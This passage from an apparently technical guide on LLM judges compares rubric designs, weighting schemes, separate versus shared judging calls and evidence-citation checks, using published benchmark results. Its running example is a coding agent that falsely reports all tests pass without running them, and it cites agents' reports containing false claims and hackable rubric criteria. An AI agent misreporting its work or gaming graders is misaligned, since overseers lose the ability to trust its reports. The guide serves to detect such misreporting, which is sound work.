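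Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured how much this matters. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. A candidate that was correct but left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. Zhang compared four designs, each of which used a single call:

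- Candidate-side: the judge lists the claims in the candidate and checks each against the reference.
- Holistic: the judge applies a rubric that names correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and robustness to style, with an instruction not to split the answer.
- Reference-side: the judge lists the claims in the reference and checks whether the candidate covers each.
- Bidirectional: the judge does both kinds of splitting.

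The questions came from three datasets, 200 from each. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answer covers several readings, and QAMPARI has questions with many correct answers. Every question had two candidate answers, one of which was an exact copy of the reference answer. The other was a wrong answer on TruthfulQA, typically a misconception, and on ASQA and QAMPARI it contained only the first half of the listed answers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

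| Dataset | Design | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Candidate-side | 97.5 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 285–336 |
| | Holistic | 97.0 | 96.8 | 93.0 | 292–365 |
| | Reference-side | 98.5 | 97.3 | 95.5 | 286–327 |
| | Bidirectional | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 378–431 |
| ASQA | Candidate-side | 77.8 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 475–570 |
| | Holistic | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 410–493 |
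| | Reference-side | 97.5 | 93.3 | 86.8 | 526–631 |
| | Bidirectional | 90.0 | 80.3 | 75.5 | 701–852 |
| QAMPARI | Candidate-side | 97.5 | 92.8 | 95.3 | 599–803 |
| | Holistic | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 420–511 |
| | Reference-side | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 689–862 |
| | Bidirectional | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 896–1,258 |

On ASQA, reference-side splitting beat the holistic rubric by 12.5 to 21.3 points and used 28–29% more tokens. Candidate-side splitting performed worst and also used more tokens than the holistic rubric. Every judge handled the exact copies easily, so nearly all of the difference comes from the half answers. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of those as partial when it split the candidate, about 47% with the holistic rubric and 87% when it split the reference.

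One ASQA question concerns the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution. The candidate answer gives only the ratification date, December 6, 1865, while the reference answer also covers the amendment's passage. If the judge splits the candidate answer into claims, it finds and confirms that one date but misses the omission. Splitting the reference answer instead makes the judge check whether the candidate covers the amendment's passage, so it marks the answer as partial.

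Reference-side splitting adds little on the other two datasets. QAMPARI answers are plain lists, which the holistic judges already graded almost perfectly, so splitting used 63–69% more tokens with no improvement. On TruthfulQA, candidate-side splitting was slightly ahead of the holistic rubric for every judge. The lead was significant for Gemini Flash Lite and for Sonnet 4.6, a fourth judge that ran only these two designs. Zhang tentatively suggests that checking claims one at a time helps a judge find contradictions, and a misconception contradicts the reference.

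Mentioning completeness in the prompt didn't fix the candidate-side design. With a prompt that asked for "factual accuracy and completeness", Opus 4.6 stayed at 78% on a 50-row sample of ASQA, while three wordings of the holistic prompt scored 88–94%. Another control gave judges the holistic instructions but made them fill in the candidate-side fields, which list claims, supported claims and unsupported claims. Accuracy was 80% for Opus 4.6 and 62% for GPT-4.1, against 88% and 72% with the ordinary holistic output, which has a field for missing points. Much of the loss may therefore come from an output format with no place for omissions, although on 50 rows these gaps amount to only four and five verdicts. All four designs also requested the verdict before the lists, so a judge that follows that order commits to a verdict before writing down any claims. Putting the lists first might give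 different results.

The ASQA result depends on how strictly omissions are labeled. Zhang built the partial answers by removing half of the reference, and reference-side splitting is designed to detect such omissions. When Zhang labeled 60 rows by hand, nine of the ASQA half answers seemed acceptable because they were correct, though not exhaustive. Under these looser labels, the ranking of the designs reversed. Candidate-side splitting got 54, 54 and 55 rows right with the three judges, the holistic rubric 52, 53 and 53, and reference-side splitting 50, 51 and 52. The candidate-side and holistic designs differ by only one or two rows, and the labels come from one person who may have known the judges' verdicts. The check is too small to show which design people would generally prefer, but it shows that the best design depends on how "supported" is defined.

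A further test used 100 answers that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote. Reference-side judges accepted only 16–38% of the full answers, probably because a good answer doesn't need to cover everything in an ASQA reference. Although the labels in this test were noisy, a reference should still contain only what an answer must include.

An atomic rubric is a reference-side list written in advance, so it too is good at catching omissions but misses false claims about anything its criteria don't cover. The earlier finding that over a third of coding agents' reports contained false or unsupported claims is a good reason to check a report's own claims as well. Asking for both checks at once may not be the best approach, since the bidirectional design did worse on ASQA than reference-side splitting alone. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of frontier models, describes a judge called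 DeCE that runs the two checks as independent prompts. DeCE derives its criteria from the reference answer to each question, some for precision (whether the answer being judged is correct in what it says) and some for recall (whether it covers what it should). A judge giving single scores had a correlation of at most 0.37 with four legal experts, and DeCE closed most of the gap between that judge and the experts' agreement with one another.

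### Deriving questions from a task: BINEVAL

Often there is no reference answer, only a task description and broad qualities such as coherence. BINEVAL, which Cho, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Don't Judge*, introduced, turns these into yes-or-no questions. A model first summarises the task prompt as explicit requirements and then breaks each requirement into questions, grouped by dimension. The judge answers every question independently, and each dimension gets a score:

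*dimension score = questions answered yes ÷ questions in the dimension*

Four yeses out of five give 0.8, which is 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5 (0.8 × 4 + 1).

The main test was SummEval, a set of summaries that people rated for fluency, coherence, consistency and relevance. With Claude as the judge, BINEVAL had the best average rank correlations with human ratings, at 0.563 (Spearman) and 0.491 (Kendall), according to NotesByLex's summary of the work, *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*. BINEVAL also had the best average on Topical-Chat, a set of dialogue replies. On QAGS, which tests whether summaries are faithful to their source, Cho and colleagues obtained linear correlations of 0.665 for CNN articles and 0.543 for XSum articles, an average of 0.604. BINEVAL's rank correlation was slightly higher than that of G-Eval, a method that reasons and then gives a single score.

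G-Eval ran on GPT-4, so the comparison changes both the judge model and the method, which makes the size of BINEVAL's lead hard to interpret. But BINEVAL running on gpt-oss, a weaker open model, also beat G-Eval. Asking one question per dimension isn't enough. UniEval, an earlier method that does this, had almost no correlation with human ratings of fluency.

BINEVAL did worse than G-Eval on relevance, the only one of the four dimensions that did not improve when Cho and colleagues used disagreements on individual questions to rewrite the prompts. NotesByLex suggests that such a broad quality can't be cleanly divided into independent checks, and other results support this. *SESSE* (2026) builds its questions from a judge's past errors. On RewardBench, it did not differ significantly from holistic judging with step-by-step reasoning, and it used about 282 calls per example. It lost accuracy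 on code and reasoning because small questions don't establish whether a whole program runs or a derivation is correct. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a more extreme case from law, in which rubric scores correlated with the quality ranking at only 0.150, compared with 0.908 for comparing answers directly.

Yes-or-no questions can be worthwhile even when overall scores don't improve. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the disagreement between judge models to subjective criteria combined with rating scales, and use checklists mainly to make ratings more consistent. Consistency should be tested separately from accuracy.

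### Defects in the rubric itself

Atomic criteria can make a judge less accurate than it would be with no criteria. Chen and colleagues report that rubrics from a simple generation prompt cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. They also cite an experiment in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by 27% on average. The model-written rubrics focused on surface features such as format and length and neglected implicit requirements.

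*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubric defects into nine types. The examples below apply these types to the coding agent.

| Defect | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The report is clear" | "The report names each file the agent changed" |
| Ungrounded verification | "The rounding is correct" | Supply the expected amounts |
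| Non-atomic criterion | "The agent ran the tests and reported any failures" | Write two criteria |
| Missing criterion | No line on the bug itself | Add one |
| Rigid criterion | "The agent ran the tests with pytest", when the task names no tool | Accept any full run of the suite |
| Redundant criteria | "The report admits the failure" next to "The report says that a test failed" | Keep one |
| Hackable criterion | "The report mentions tests at least three times" | Require the actual result |
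| Misaligned criterion | "The agent tidied up the whole module" | Delete it |
| Miscalibrated weights | Five points for naming files, one for disclosing a failure | Raise the weight, or make disclosure a must-pass criterion |

Asking a model to find these defects isn't very reliable. Aich and colleagues took 60 expert-written rubrics, planted one type of defect at a time, and gave Claude Opus 4.8 both the defective versions and the clean originals. The model identified the right category in 56.7% of cases and recognised only 18% of the clean rubrics as clean. A simple classifier reached 75.0% using 17 statistics about the rubrics, but its inputs were changes from the clean version, which a team with a doubtful rubric doesn't have.

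Average relevance scores can make a bad rubric look better. Merging two criteria into one raised the rubric's average, because a compound criterion relates to more of the task. A team that selects generated rubrics by average relevance will therefore favour compound criteria, so it should also check the number of criteria.

Tkachenko and colleagues test criteria on real responses. They sample five responses from a strong model and three from a weak one, judge each three times on every criterion, and subtract the weak model's pass rate from the strong model's. If the difference is below −0.10, they delete the criterion. This takes little effort and catches criteria that reward the wrong thing, but a stronger model isn't better on every point. Applied without thought, the rule could delete an honesty criterion that exposes a strong model's bad habit.

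### Weighting the criteria

Even expert rubrics can have poor weights. Aich and colleagues asked five simulated experts, all personas of GPT-5.5, which criteria were essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where a comparison was possible, the less essential criteria tended to carry more points. Human experts might disagree with the simulated panel, so the exact share is uncertain.

The same study calculated how much of its score a response would keep if it failed only the essential criterion with the lowest weight. The average was 95%, so under an ordinary pass mark of 80 or 90%, many of these rubrics would pass a response that failed an essential criterion.

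Equal weights have the same problem. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that names the wrong capital of France but has a heading and a friendly closing. If correctness, heading and closing count equally, this response scores two thirds, while a plain correct answer scores one third.

Their remedy, ICW, derives weights from comparisons between pairs of criteria. A model is asked about each pair in both orders, and its choice of the more important criterion for the task counts only if the two answers agree. The more important criterion should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight. Because comparisons can conflict, ICW uses the weights that fit them best overall (the principal eigenvector of the comparison matrix) and repeats the comparisons if they conflict too much. Ten criteria need 90 comparisons per round, but ICW computes the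 weights only once per task and uses them for all responses.

Suppose correctness outranks two equally ranked style criteria. If it weighs three times as much as each of them, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and a correct answer that fails both style criteria beats a wrong answer that meets both by 0.6 to 0.4. If it weighs only twice as much, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the two answers tie. Adding enough style criteria would make the wrong answer win, so no fixed multiple protects an essential criterion against an unlimited number of minor ones.

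Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six sets of response pairs with known preferences. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response got the higher score. "Direct" means that a model assigned all the weights at once. "Overlap-adjusted" refers to RRD-WU, which gives less weight to correlated criteria without considering their importance.

| Benchmark | Equal | Direct | Overlap-adjusted | ICW |
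|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench Chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench Chat-Hard | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2 Precise-IF | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

ICW gained an average of 2.6 points over equal weights, while direct weighting gained almost nothing. Adjusting for overlap gave about three fifths of ICW's gain, so removing redundant criteria by hand is a sensible first step. The ICW figures may be slightly too high because Yang and colleagues chose the multiple and the conflict threshold separately for each benchmark. The gains are also small compared with the effect of replacing bad criteria with good ones.

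### All must pass, or a weighted sum

Requiring every criterion to pass protects essential conditions, but it also compounds the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly fails a compliant output on each of *n* criteria with probability *f*, and the errors are independent, then:

*chance that a fully compliant output passes = (1 − f)ⁿ*

If an output must pass all ten criteria and the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing it on each, a flawless output passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To pass 95% of flawless outputs, the judge would need a false-fail rate of about 0.5% per criterion.

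Errors are rarely independent, because a long or confusing transcript can cause several at once. The share of compliant outputs that pass would be 95% if the errors on all ten criteria always fell on the same outputs, and 50% if they never coincided. The 60% figure is therefore a planning estimate, and the hand-labeled sample gives the actual rate.

A weighted sum tolerates these errors, but also real violations. Suppose the judge also wrongly passes a violated criterion 20% of the time. The table compares three rules for ten criteria, four of them essential, again assuming independent errors.

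| Rule | Fully compliant output passes | Output that violates one essential criterion passes |
|---|---|---|
| All ten must pass | 60% | 13% |
| At least eight of the ten must pass | 99% | 94% |
| All four essential criteria and at least four of the other six must pass | 81% | 17% |

The eight-of-ten rule rarely catches a single essential violation, even though the judge spots it four times in five. Unequal weights help only if they are extreme. Tkachenko and colleagues give 5 points to critical criteria, 3 to major and 1 to minor. If the five essential criteria for the billing report count as critical and naming the failing tests counts as minor, the report earns 20 of 26 points, or 77%, without disclosing the failure, and would pass if the pass mark were 75%.

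Sums also don't account for dependencies between criteria, as Chen and colleagues note. A response can get points for a later step even when the step it depends on has failed. For a release decision, the mixed rule in the last row is usually the best starting point, with few essential criteria because each one adds false fails. A weighted sum is better for ranking outputs or tracking progress, where the team wants a minor fault to lower the score only slightly.

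## Judging criteria one at a time or together

After making a rubric atomic, the developer still has to decide how to present it to the judge. The six criteria in the billing rubric could go out in six separate calls, each with the task, the log, the report and one criterion, or in one shared call that returns six verdicts. The shared call costs less, but the judge then reads each criterion alongside the other five, which can change its verdict.

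### One rule alone and the same rule among 57

In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a much longer list. They shortened 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, to headlines such as "Be warm" or "Do not lie". Six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemma-4-31B, assessed 500 conversations with AI models. Each judge saw every rule in a separate call and all 57 in a shared call, where it had to give a verdict on each rule in JSON and then one on the whole set. Judges could answer yes (the reply violates the rule), no or unsure. Every call ran five times.

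In one conversation, a parent wants a plain yes or no on whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The reply calls it generally safe for short-term use, gives a dose range and suggests trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 was shown only the rule against regulated advice, it found a violation because the reply gave specific doses and a personal recommendation. It found no violations when shown all 57 rules together, although its reasoning mentioned the dosing and the lack of advice to consult a pediatrician, which it treated as "a minor concern".

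Other cases look more like reduced scrutiny. One reply urged a passenger who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over from a drunker driver. When GPT-OSS-120B checked the reply against only the rule on encouraging illicit behavior, it reasoned at length about drunk driving and found a violation. It cleared the reply when it judged that rule together with others in one call, where it wrote two short sentences about the rule.

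Depending on the judge, 37 to 45 of the 57 rules (64.9% to 78.9%) had significantly different violation rates in the two settings, and almost all of these shifts were towards leniency in the shared call. A rule can shift significantly even if most of its verdicts stay the same. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules such as "Be concise and conversational" and "Be creative", where leniency does little harm. But all six judges also became less likely to report violations of a safety rule that forbids a model to pursue objectives other than those it was given.

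### Measuring inconsistency across a whole set

To compare the two settings for a whole set of rules, Liao and colleagues code yes as 1, unsure as ½ and no as 0. A judge is inconsistent on a conversation if:

*verdict on the whole set ≠ highest verdict on any rule judged alone*

In the melatonin case, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. The formula assumes that the set is broken if any rule is broken, and that the verdict on the set is unsure if no rule is broken but the verdict on at least one rule is unsure. The inconsistency rate is the share of conversations on which the two sides differ.

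The inconsistency in this test comes from the verdicts on individual rules, which differ between the shared call and the separate ones. Liao and colleagues ruled out the possibility that judges combine the 57 verdicts badly by comparing the whole-set verdict with the rule verdicts from the same shared call. These matched almost perfectly.

The inconsistency rate also rose with the number of rules. With two randomly chosen rules it was roughly 10–30%, depending on the judge, and with all 57 it was 40–80%.

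### Attempts to make the verdicts agree

The easiest fix is a better prompt. If a prompt asks only whether the reply breaks any rule, judges take different approaches. Gemma-4-31B usually checked the rules it rated most likely to be broken, while Olmo-3-32B usually went through the whole list but sometimes focused on one rule and skipped the rest. Requiring a JSON verdict on every rule reduced inconsistency for Olmo-3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna, but increased it for Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5. The format ensures that every rule gets a verdict, but that verdict may differ from the one the judge would give if it checked the rule alone.

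Training had a larger effect. Liao and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B by reinforcement learning. The reward rose with the probability that the model's whole-set verdict would match the combined verdicts of the untrained model's separate calls. On held-out conversations, inconsistency fell from 0.709 to 0.375. The trained model changed 36.4% of its whole-set verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules, so the whole-set verdicts had moved towards the separate ones, as intended. It also used more reasoning tokens, about 2,200 per set instead of 1,600. The researchers point out that they could equally have trained the separate verdicts to match the whole-set ones. Training can therefore narrow the gap, but the result doesn't show that the judge became more accurate.

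A third approach keeps the judge and rewrites the rules. RuleForge automates this by having one model revise the rules to remove ambiguity while another looks for conversations on which differently prompted copies of the judge still disagree. The two best rewrites from ten runs both added explicit priorities between rules and exemptions from some of them. They made Gemma-4-31B consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of held-out conversations where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent on only 4.0% where it had been consistent. Such a rewrite can also change what the rules require, so a person should check it.

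Explicit priorities don't help every judge. OpenAI's document ranks its rules in five levels of authority, but the main experiment left those levels out. Restoring them reduced inconsistency for three judges, increased it for two and made no significant difference for the sixth. Even when Liao and colleagues counted missed violations only for the highest-ranking rules, every judge was inconsistent on at least 20% of conversations.

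### Inconsistent verdicts are not necessarily wrong

None of these figures shows which verdicts are right, because the 500 conversations have no reference labels. The shared call may be too lenient, or the separate calls may be too strict.

A judge that checks 57 rules in separate calls has 57 chances to report a false violation. By the compounding calculation used earlier for false fails, a judge that wrongly reports a violation in 1% of independent checks would flag 44% of flawless replies under 57 rules, but only 2% under two. If that judge checked every reply twice and context had no effect on it, its two overall verdicts would differ on 49% of flawless replies with 57 rules and on 4% with two. Some of the growth in inconsistency could therefore be noise. But noise would not shift verdicts on individual rules almost always in the same direction, so the leniency is a real effect of context.

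A more lenient judgment can be the better one. Read alone, "Be creative" seems to rule out any plain answer to a medical question, though hardly anyone who knew the other rules would object to one. The headlines also omit the explanations and examples in OpenAI's document, which probably makes judgments based on a single headline harsher than they would be with the full text.

Liao and colleagues cite two long-standing rules of statutory interpretation: a text must be read as a whole, and its provisions should be read as compatible where possible. Suppose the billing rubric also limited the report to three sentences. An agent with 30 failing tests could hardly name them all within that limit, so separate calls would fail one criterion or the other. A judge given both criteria might excuse the omission or the extra length, but the developer wouldn't know which. It is better to write the exception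 into the criterion, for example "names every failing test, or gives the number and a link if there are more than five", so that each separate call contains the context it needs. Liao and colleagues did something similar by including in the separate calls any priority rules and any rules that the judged rule mentioned.

Training a judge for consistency can reduce its agreement with a reference judge. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained judges to reason in a shared call as they would in separate ones. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with yes-or-no criteria, training raised the agreement between Qwen3-8B's shared-call and separate-call verdicts from 81.9% to 87.4%. But the agreement of its shared-call verdicts with GPT-4.1 fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. Before training, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B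 had agreed with GPT-4.1 more often in shared calls than in separate ones, while the reverse was true of two larger Qwen models. GPT-4.1 is only another judge, so these figures are weak evidence about accuracy, but they give no reason to treat separate verdicts as the correct ones.

On the medical conversations in that study, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in both settings on 88.7% of individual criteria. It matched on every criterion in only 36% of conversations, which is the study's best-known figure. This is close to the expected rate, since nine criteria at 88.7% would all match about 34% of the time (0.887⁹). A pass that depends on every criterion is therefore much less stable than the individual verdicts.

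### Comparing both methods with labels

Labeled data can show which method is more accurate. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-32B judged whether a response met a single requirement of an instruction. The models judged each requirement in a separate call or several in the same call, with or without writing out their reasoning first. The table shows their balanced accuracy in percent.

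| Calls | Reasoning | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Yes | 82.2 | 77.4 |
| Separate | No | 75.5 | 69.0 |
| Shared | Yes | 70.4 | 69.9 |
| Shared | No | 63.4 | 61.0 |

Judging each criterion in a separate call was 7 to 12 points more accurate than judging them together in a shared call, and reasoning added another 7 to 9 points. Separate calls without reasoning were about as accurate as shared calls with reasoning for Qwen2.5-32B, and more accurate for GPT-4.1.

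However, the way Pan and colleagues built the benchmark favors separate calls. Four strong judges first assessed each full list of criteria in a shared call, and the team kept only the criteria on which they disagreed. The same judges then reassessed these criteria one at a time, and where they now agreed, their verdict became the label. Two reasoning models assessed the remaining cases, and the team dropped any on which those models disagreed. In a check of 160 items, people agreed with the labels 85% of the time. The gap between separate and shared calls is probably much smaller for ordinary criteria.

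Judges also agreed more with one another in separate calls with reasoning than in shared calls without it. When three judges scored the same set of responses in shared calls, their scores ranged from 55% for GPT-5.1 to 80% for GPT-4o, so switching judges could change the score by up to 25 points. In separate calls, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%, which reduces the largest possible change to 12 points. Because reasoning and call type changed together, these ranges don't show how much each contributed.

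RuVerBench has human labels and material much closer to the billing example. Peng and colleagues reran six judges on a fifth of the benchmark with several criteria per call. On research reports, accuracy changed little, rising for some judges and falling for others. On the much longer coding transcripts, every judge lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the judge having to check several criteria at once against evidence scattered across tool calls, edits, failures and repairs.

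The size of these losses is uncertain because a fifth of the coding pairs would contain only about 29 fails, spread over four categories. One changed verdict on a fail moves the score by nearly two points. But all six judges lost accuracy, so the direction of the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Newer judges on shorter texts

In the broadest comparison, judging each criterion in a separate call had no general advantage over judging them together. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, mainly compare language models with classifiers that return probabilities without text. They also ran three inexpensive LLM judges both ways on about 5,000 text-criterion pairs from nine human-labeled datasets. The texts are short answers, dialogues and essays, and the dialogues and essays are at most 1,114 words long.

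Three judges on nine sets give 27 comparisons. When each comparison was tested individually, four showed a significant change in accuracy, with the shared call more accurate in two and less accurate in two. Only the two gains remained significant after the main correction for the number of tests. On the two sets with yes-or-no checklists, the closest to an atomic rubric, no judge's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 points.

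Both significant gains were on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English. GPT-5.6 Luna gained 5.9 points in the shared call and Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 6.1. Both had graded too harshly in separate calls and became more lenient in the shared call. On average, Luna's scores went from 1.28 levels too low to 1.05, and Gemini's from 0.77 to 0.67. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash became slightly harsher and did not gain. Greater leniency improved Luna's grading on these essays. Luna also became more lenient in the study by Liao and colleagues, but nobody could tell whether that was an improvement there.

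*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found that shared calls did better on a different task. Twelve judges compared pairs of answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could call a tie on each. They were scored by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each possible verdict and gives every verdict equal weight. Separate calls scored 0.2 points lower than shared calls on average when judges gave no written reasons, and 3.0 points lower when they did. With written reasons, all twelve judges scored lower on separate calls.

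When judges assessed each criterion in a separate call, their reasons were twice as long, but human explanations supported them less well. A judge that has to write about truthfulness alone may look for a difference where people saw none, since annotators called a tie on truthfulness in 72% of pairs and the judges generally called too few ties. The five criteria are broad and overlap, so the result may not apply to a narrow question such as whether the agent ran the tests. Each judge answered only once, so the study did not measure how much a judge's score would vary between runs.

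A halo effect occurs when a general impression of a piece of work influences the scores for separate qualities. Rao and Callison-Burch give this as a reason to treat separate calls as the main method. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found no credible evidence that LLM judges show more halo than trained human raters. However, its comparisons depended heavily on how the scores were calibrated, so the question remains open.

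### Subtracting the rerun noise

Some verdicts that differ between separate and shared calls would also have changed on a rerun. Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often verdicts change on a rerun by resending a tenth of the shared calls. For that tenth, the last column of the table shows how much more often verdicts differed between the two methods than between identical shared calls.

| Judge | Verdicts that differ between separate and shared calls | Verdicts that change when the shared call is repeated | Extra changes between methods (percentage points) |
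|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 10.3 |

On the repeated items, ordinary rerun noise accounts for between half and two thirds of the differences, so without the reruns the effect of grouping the criteria would have looked two to three times as large. All three remaining differences are significantly above zero, so grouping does affect verdicts. They may be slightly too high, because the separate and shared runs were eight days apart and a provider could have updated its model between them.

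Many verdicts can change while accuracy stays almost the same. DeepSeek's verdicts differed on more than a fifth of all pairs, yet its accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, because the changes corrected about as many errors as they introduced.

### Calls, tokens and money

In the comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.82 times as much for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini, and 1.56 times for DeepSeek at list prices. Costs rose less than the number of requests mainly because a judge generates reasoning and a verdict for every criterion in either mode, and output tokens make up much of the bill when the judged text is short.

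Long transcripts change the calculation, because each separate call has to include the whole transcript again. Suppose that each of six verdicts takes 500 output tokens and that an output token costs six times as much as an input token. Leaving out the instructions, the costs in units of one input token are:

| Judged material | Six separate calls | One shared call | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer of 500 tokens | 21,000 | 18,500 | 1.1 |
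| Transcript of 49,400 tokens | 314,400 | 67,400 | 4.7 |
| The same transcript, cached after the first call | 92,100 | 67,400 | 1.4 |

The last row assumes that the provider stores the transcript after the first call and charges a tenth of the normal price to read it again. The discount applies only if the calls begin with the same text, so the prompt should start with the task, the log and the report, and end with the criterion. The software that Rao and Callison-Burch used puts the criterion first, so their separate calls could share little more than the opening instructions. The judge still produces a fresh verdict on each call, because the provider stores only the input and not the reply.

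The full 57-rule test is expensive with either prompt order. For 500 conversations and five runs, each judge needs 142,500 calls to assess the rules separately, compared with 2,500 to assess them together. A team with a long rubric can reduce the cost by testing only its essential criteria separately, on a sample of outputs.

For the billing agent, separate calls are the safer default because the log is long and the evidence is scattered. Each of the five essential criteria should get its own call, with any exceptions written into the criterion. The criterion on naming every failing test is not essential, and it depends on the same test run and report as the criterion on admitting a failure. These two could share a call if the labeled sample shows that the admission is still judged as accurately. For short answers with a simple checklist, one shared call is a reasonable starting point. A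 team that uses shared calls should also vary the order of the criteria on part of the sample, because order alone can change verdicts. When Yu and colleagues shuffled the criteria for scoring scientific answers from 0 to 4, Qwen3-14B kept every score the same for only 26% of answers.

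## Unsupported passes: requiring cited evidence

Suppose this time the billing agent edits the rounding function, never runs the test suite, and reports, "I fixed the rounding bug and all 42 tests pass." The judge receives the log, the report and a single criterion: the agent ran the full test suite after its last code edit. The judge answers "pass" even though the log contains no test run, so it has accepted the agent's claim as proof.

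The usual remedy is to require a quotation for every pass and have a program check it.

### Whether the evidence reaches the judge

A judge can only cite evidence it has been given. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a question-answering system that was asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system replied that its retrieved passages gave no basis for an answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed to a price range that the system had overlooked. On 1,100 claims from several datasets, access to the source document raised the balanced accuracy of three judges from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document it was far less accurate than the cheapest judge with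 it.

A judge can appear to catch faults it cannot see. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the type. But its input was the same as for the clean runs, so it would have flagged the clean runs just as often. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

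A judge told to check an agent's work can still miss false claims of success. Advani gave five judges full customer-service conversations, including the results of the agent's actions, and measured how well they separated false successes from real ones. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, even when the prompt listed five completion criteria to verify or told the judge to go through the conversation turn by turn. These failures arose naturally and were probably harder to spot than Mohammadi's planted faults. The judges also returned only a verdict and a confidence value, with no evidence that a program could check.

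### Quotation first, verdict last

The evidence-first rubric wording described earlier is meant to make the judge look for support before it decides. The procedure below also checks whether the judge found any.

1. Number the lines of the log and the report, and mark each as an agent's message, a user's message, a command or a command's output.
2. Specify for each criterion which kinds of line count as evidence.
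3. Have the judge return, in this order, the line number, an exact quotation, one sentence on how the quotation meets the criterion, and the verdict.
4. Have a program check that the line exists, is of an allowed kind and contains the quotation word for word.
5. If a pass has no valid quotation, reject it and ask the judge once more. If that fails too, send the criterion to a person or return undecided, a verdict that the section after next covers.

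Step 2 is easy to forget. A program that searched the report as well as the log would find the words "all 42 tests pass" and accept them. Only commands and their output should count as evidence for the test criterion, and only the report should count for the disclosure criterion. The judge should also quote the command together with its output, because an agent can print "42 passed" without running the tests.

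A rejected pass should not count as a fail, because the agent may have done everything right while the judge misquoted the log.

A judge may quote a passage that is in the log but is irrelevant to the criterion, or is relevant but doesn't prove it was met. The table shows passages that a judge might cite from different logs as proof that the agent ran the full test suite after its last edit.

| Passage offered | Exists in the log | Relevant | Sufficient |
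|---|---|---|---|
| "All 42 tests pass", from the final report | No | – | – |
| A command that opens the refund tests for reading | Yes | No | No |
| A run of the rounding tests, "3 passed" | Yes | Yes | No, it covers three tests out of 42 |
| A full run, "42 passed", followed by another edit | Yes | Yes | No, the code changed afterwards |
| A full run, "42 passed", with no later edit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

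Only the existence of cited evidence can be checked mechanically. Assessing its relevance and sufficiency requires judgment, so errors are possible again. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested procedures in which cited passages could overturn a judge's verdict. The procedures could not detect off-topic passages, and every version overturned six to eight correct verdicts.

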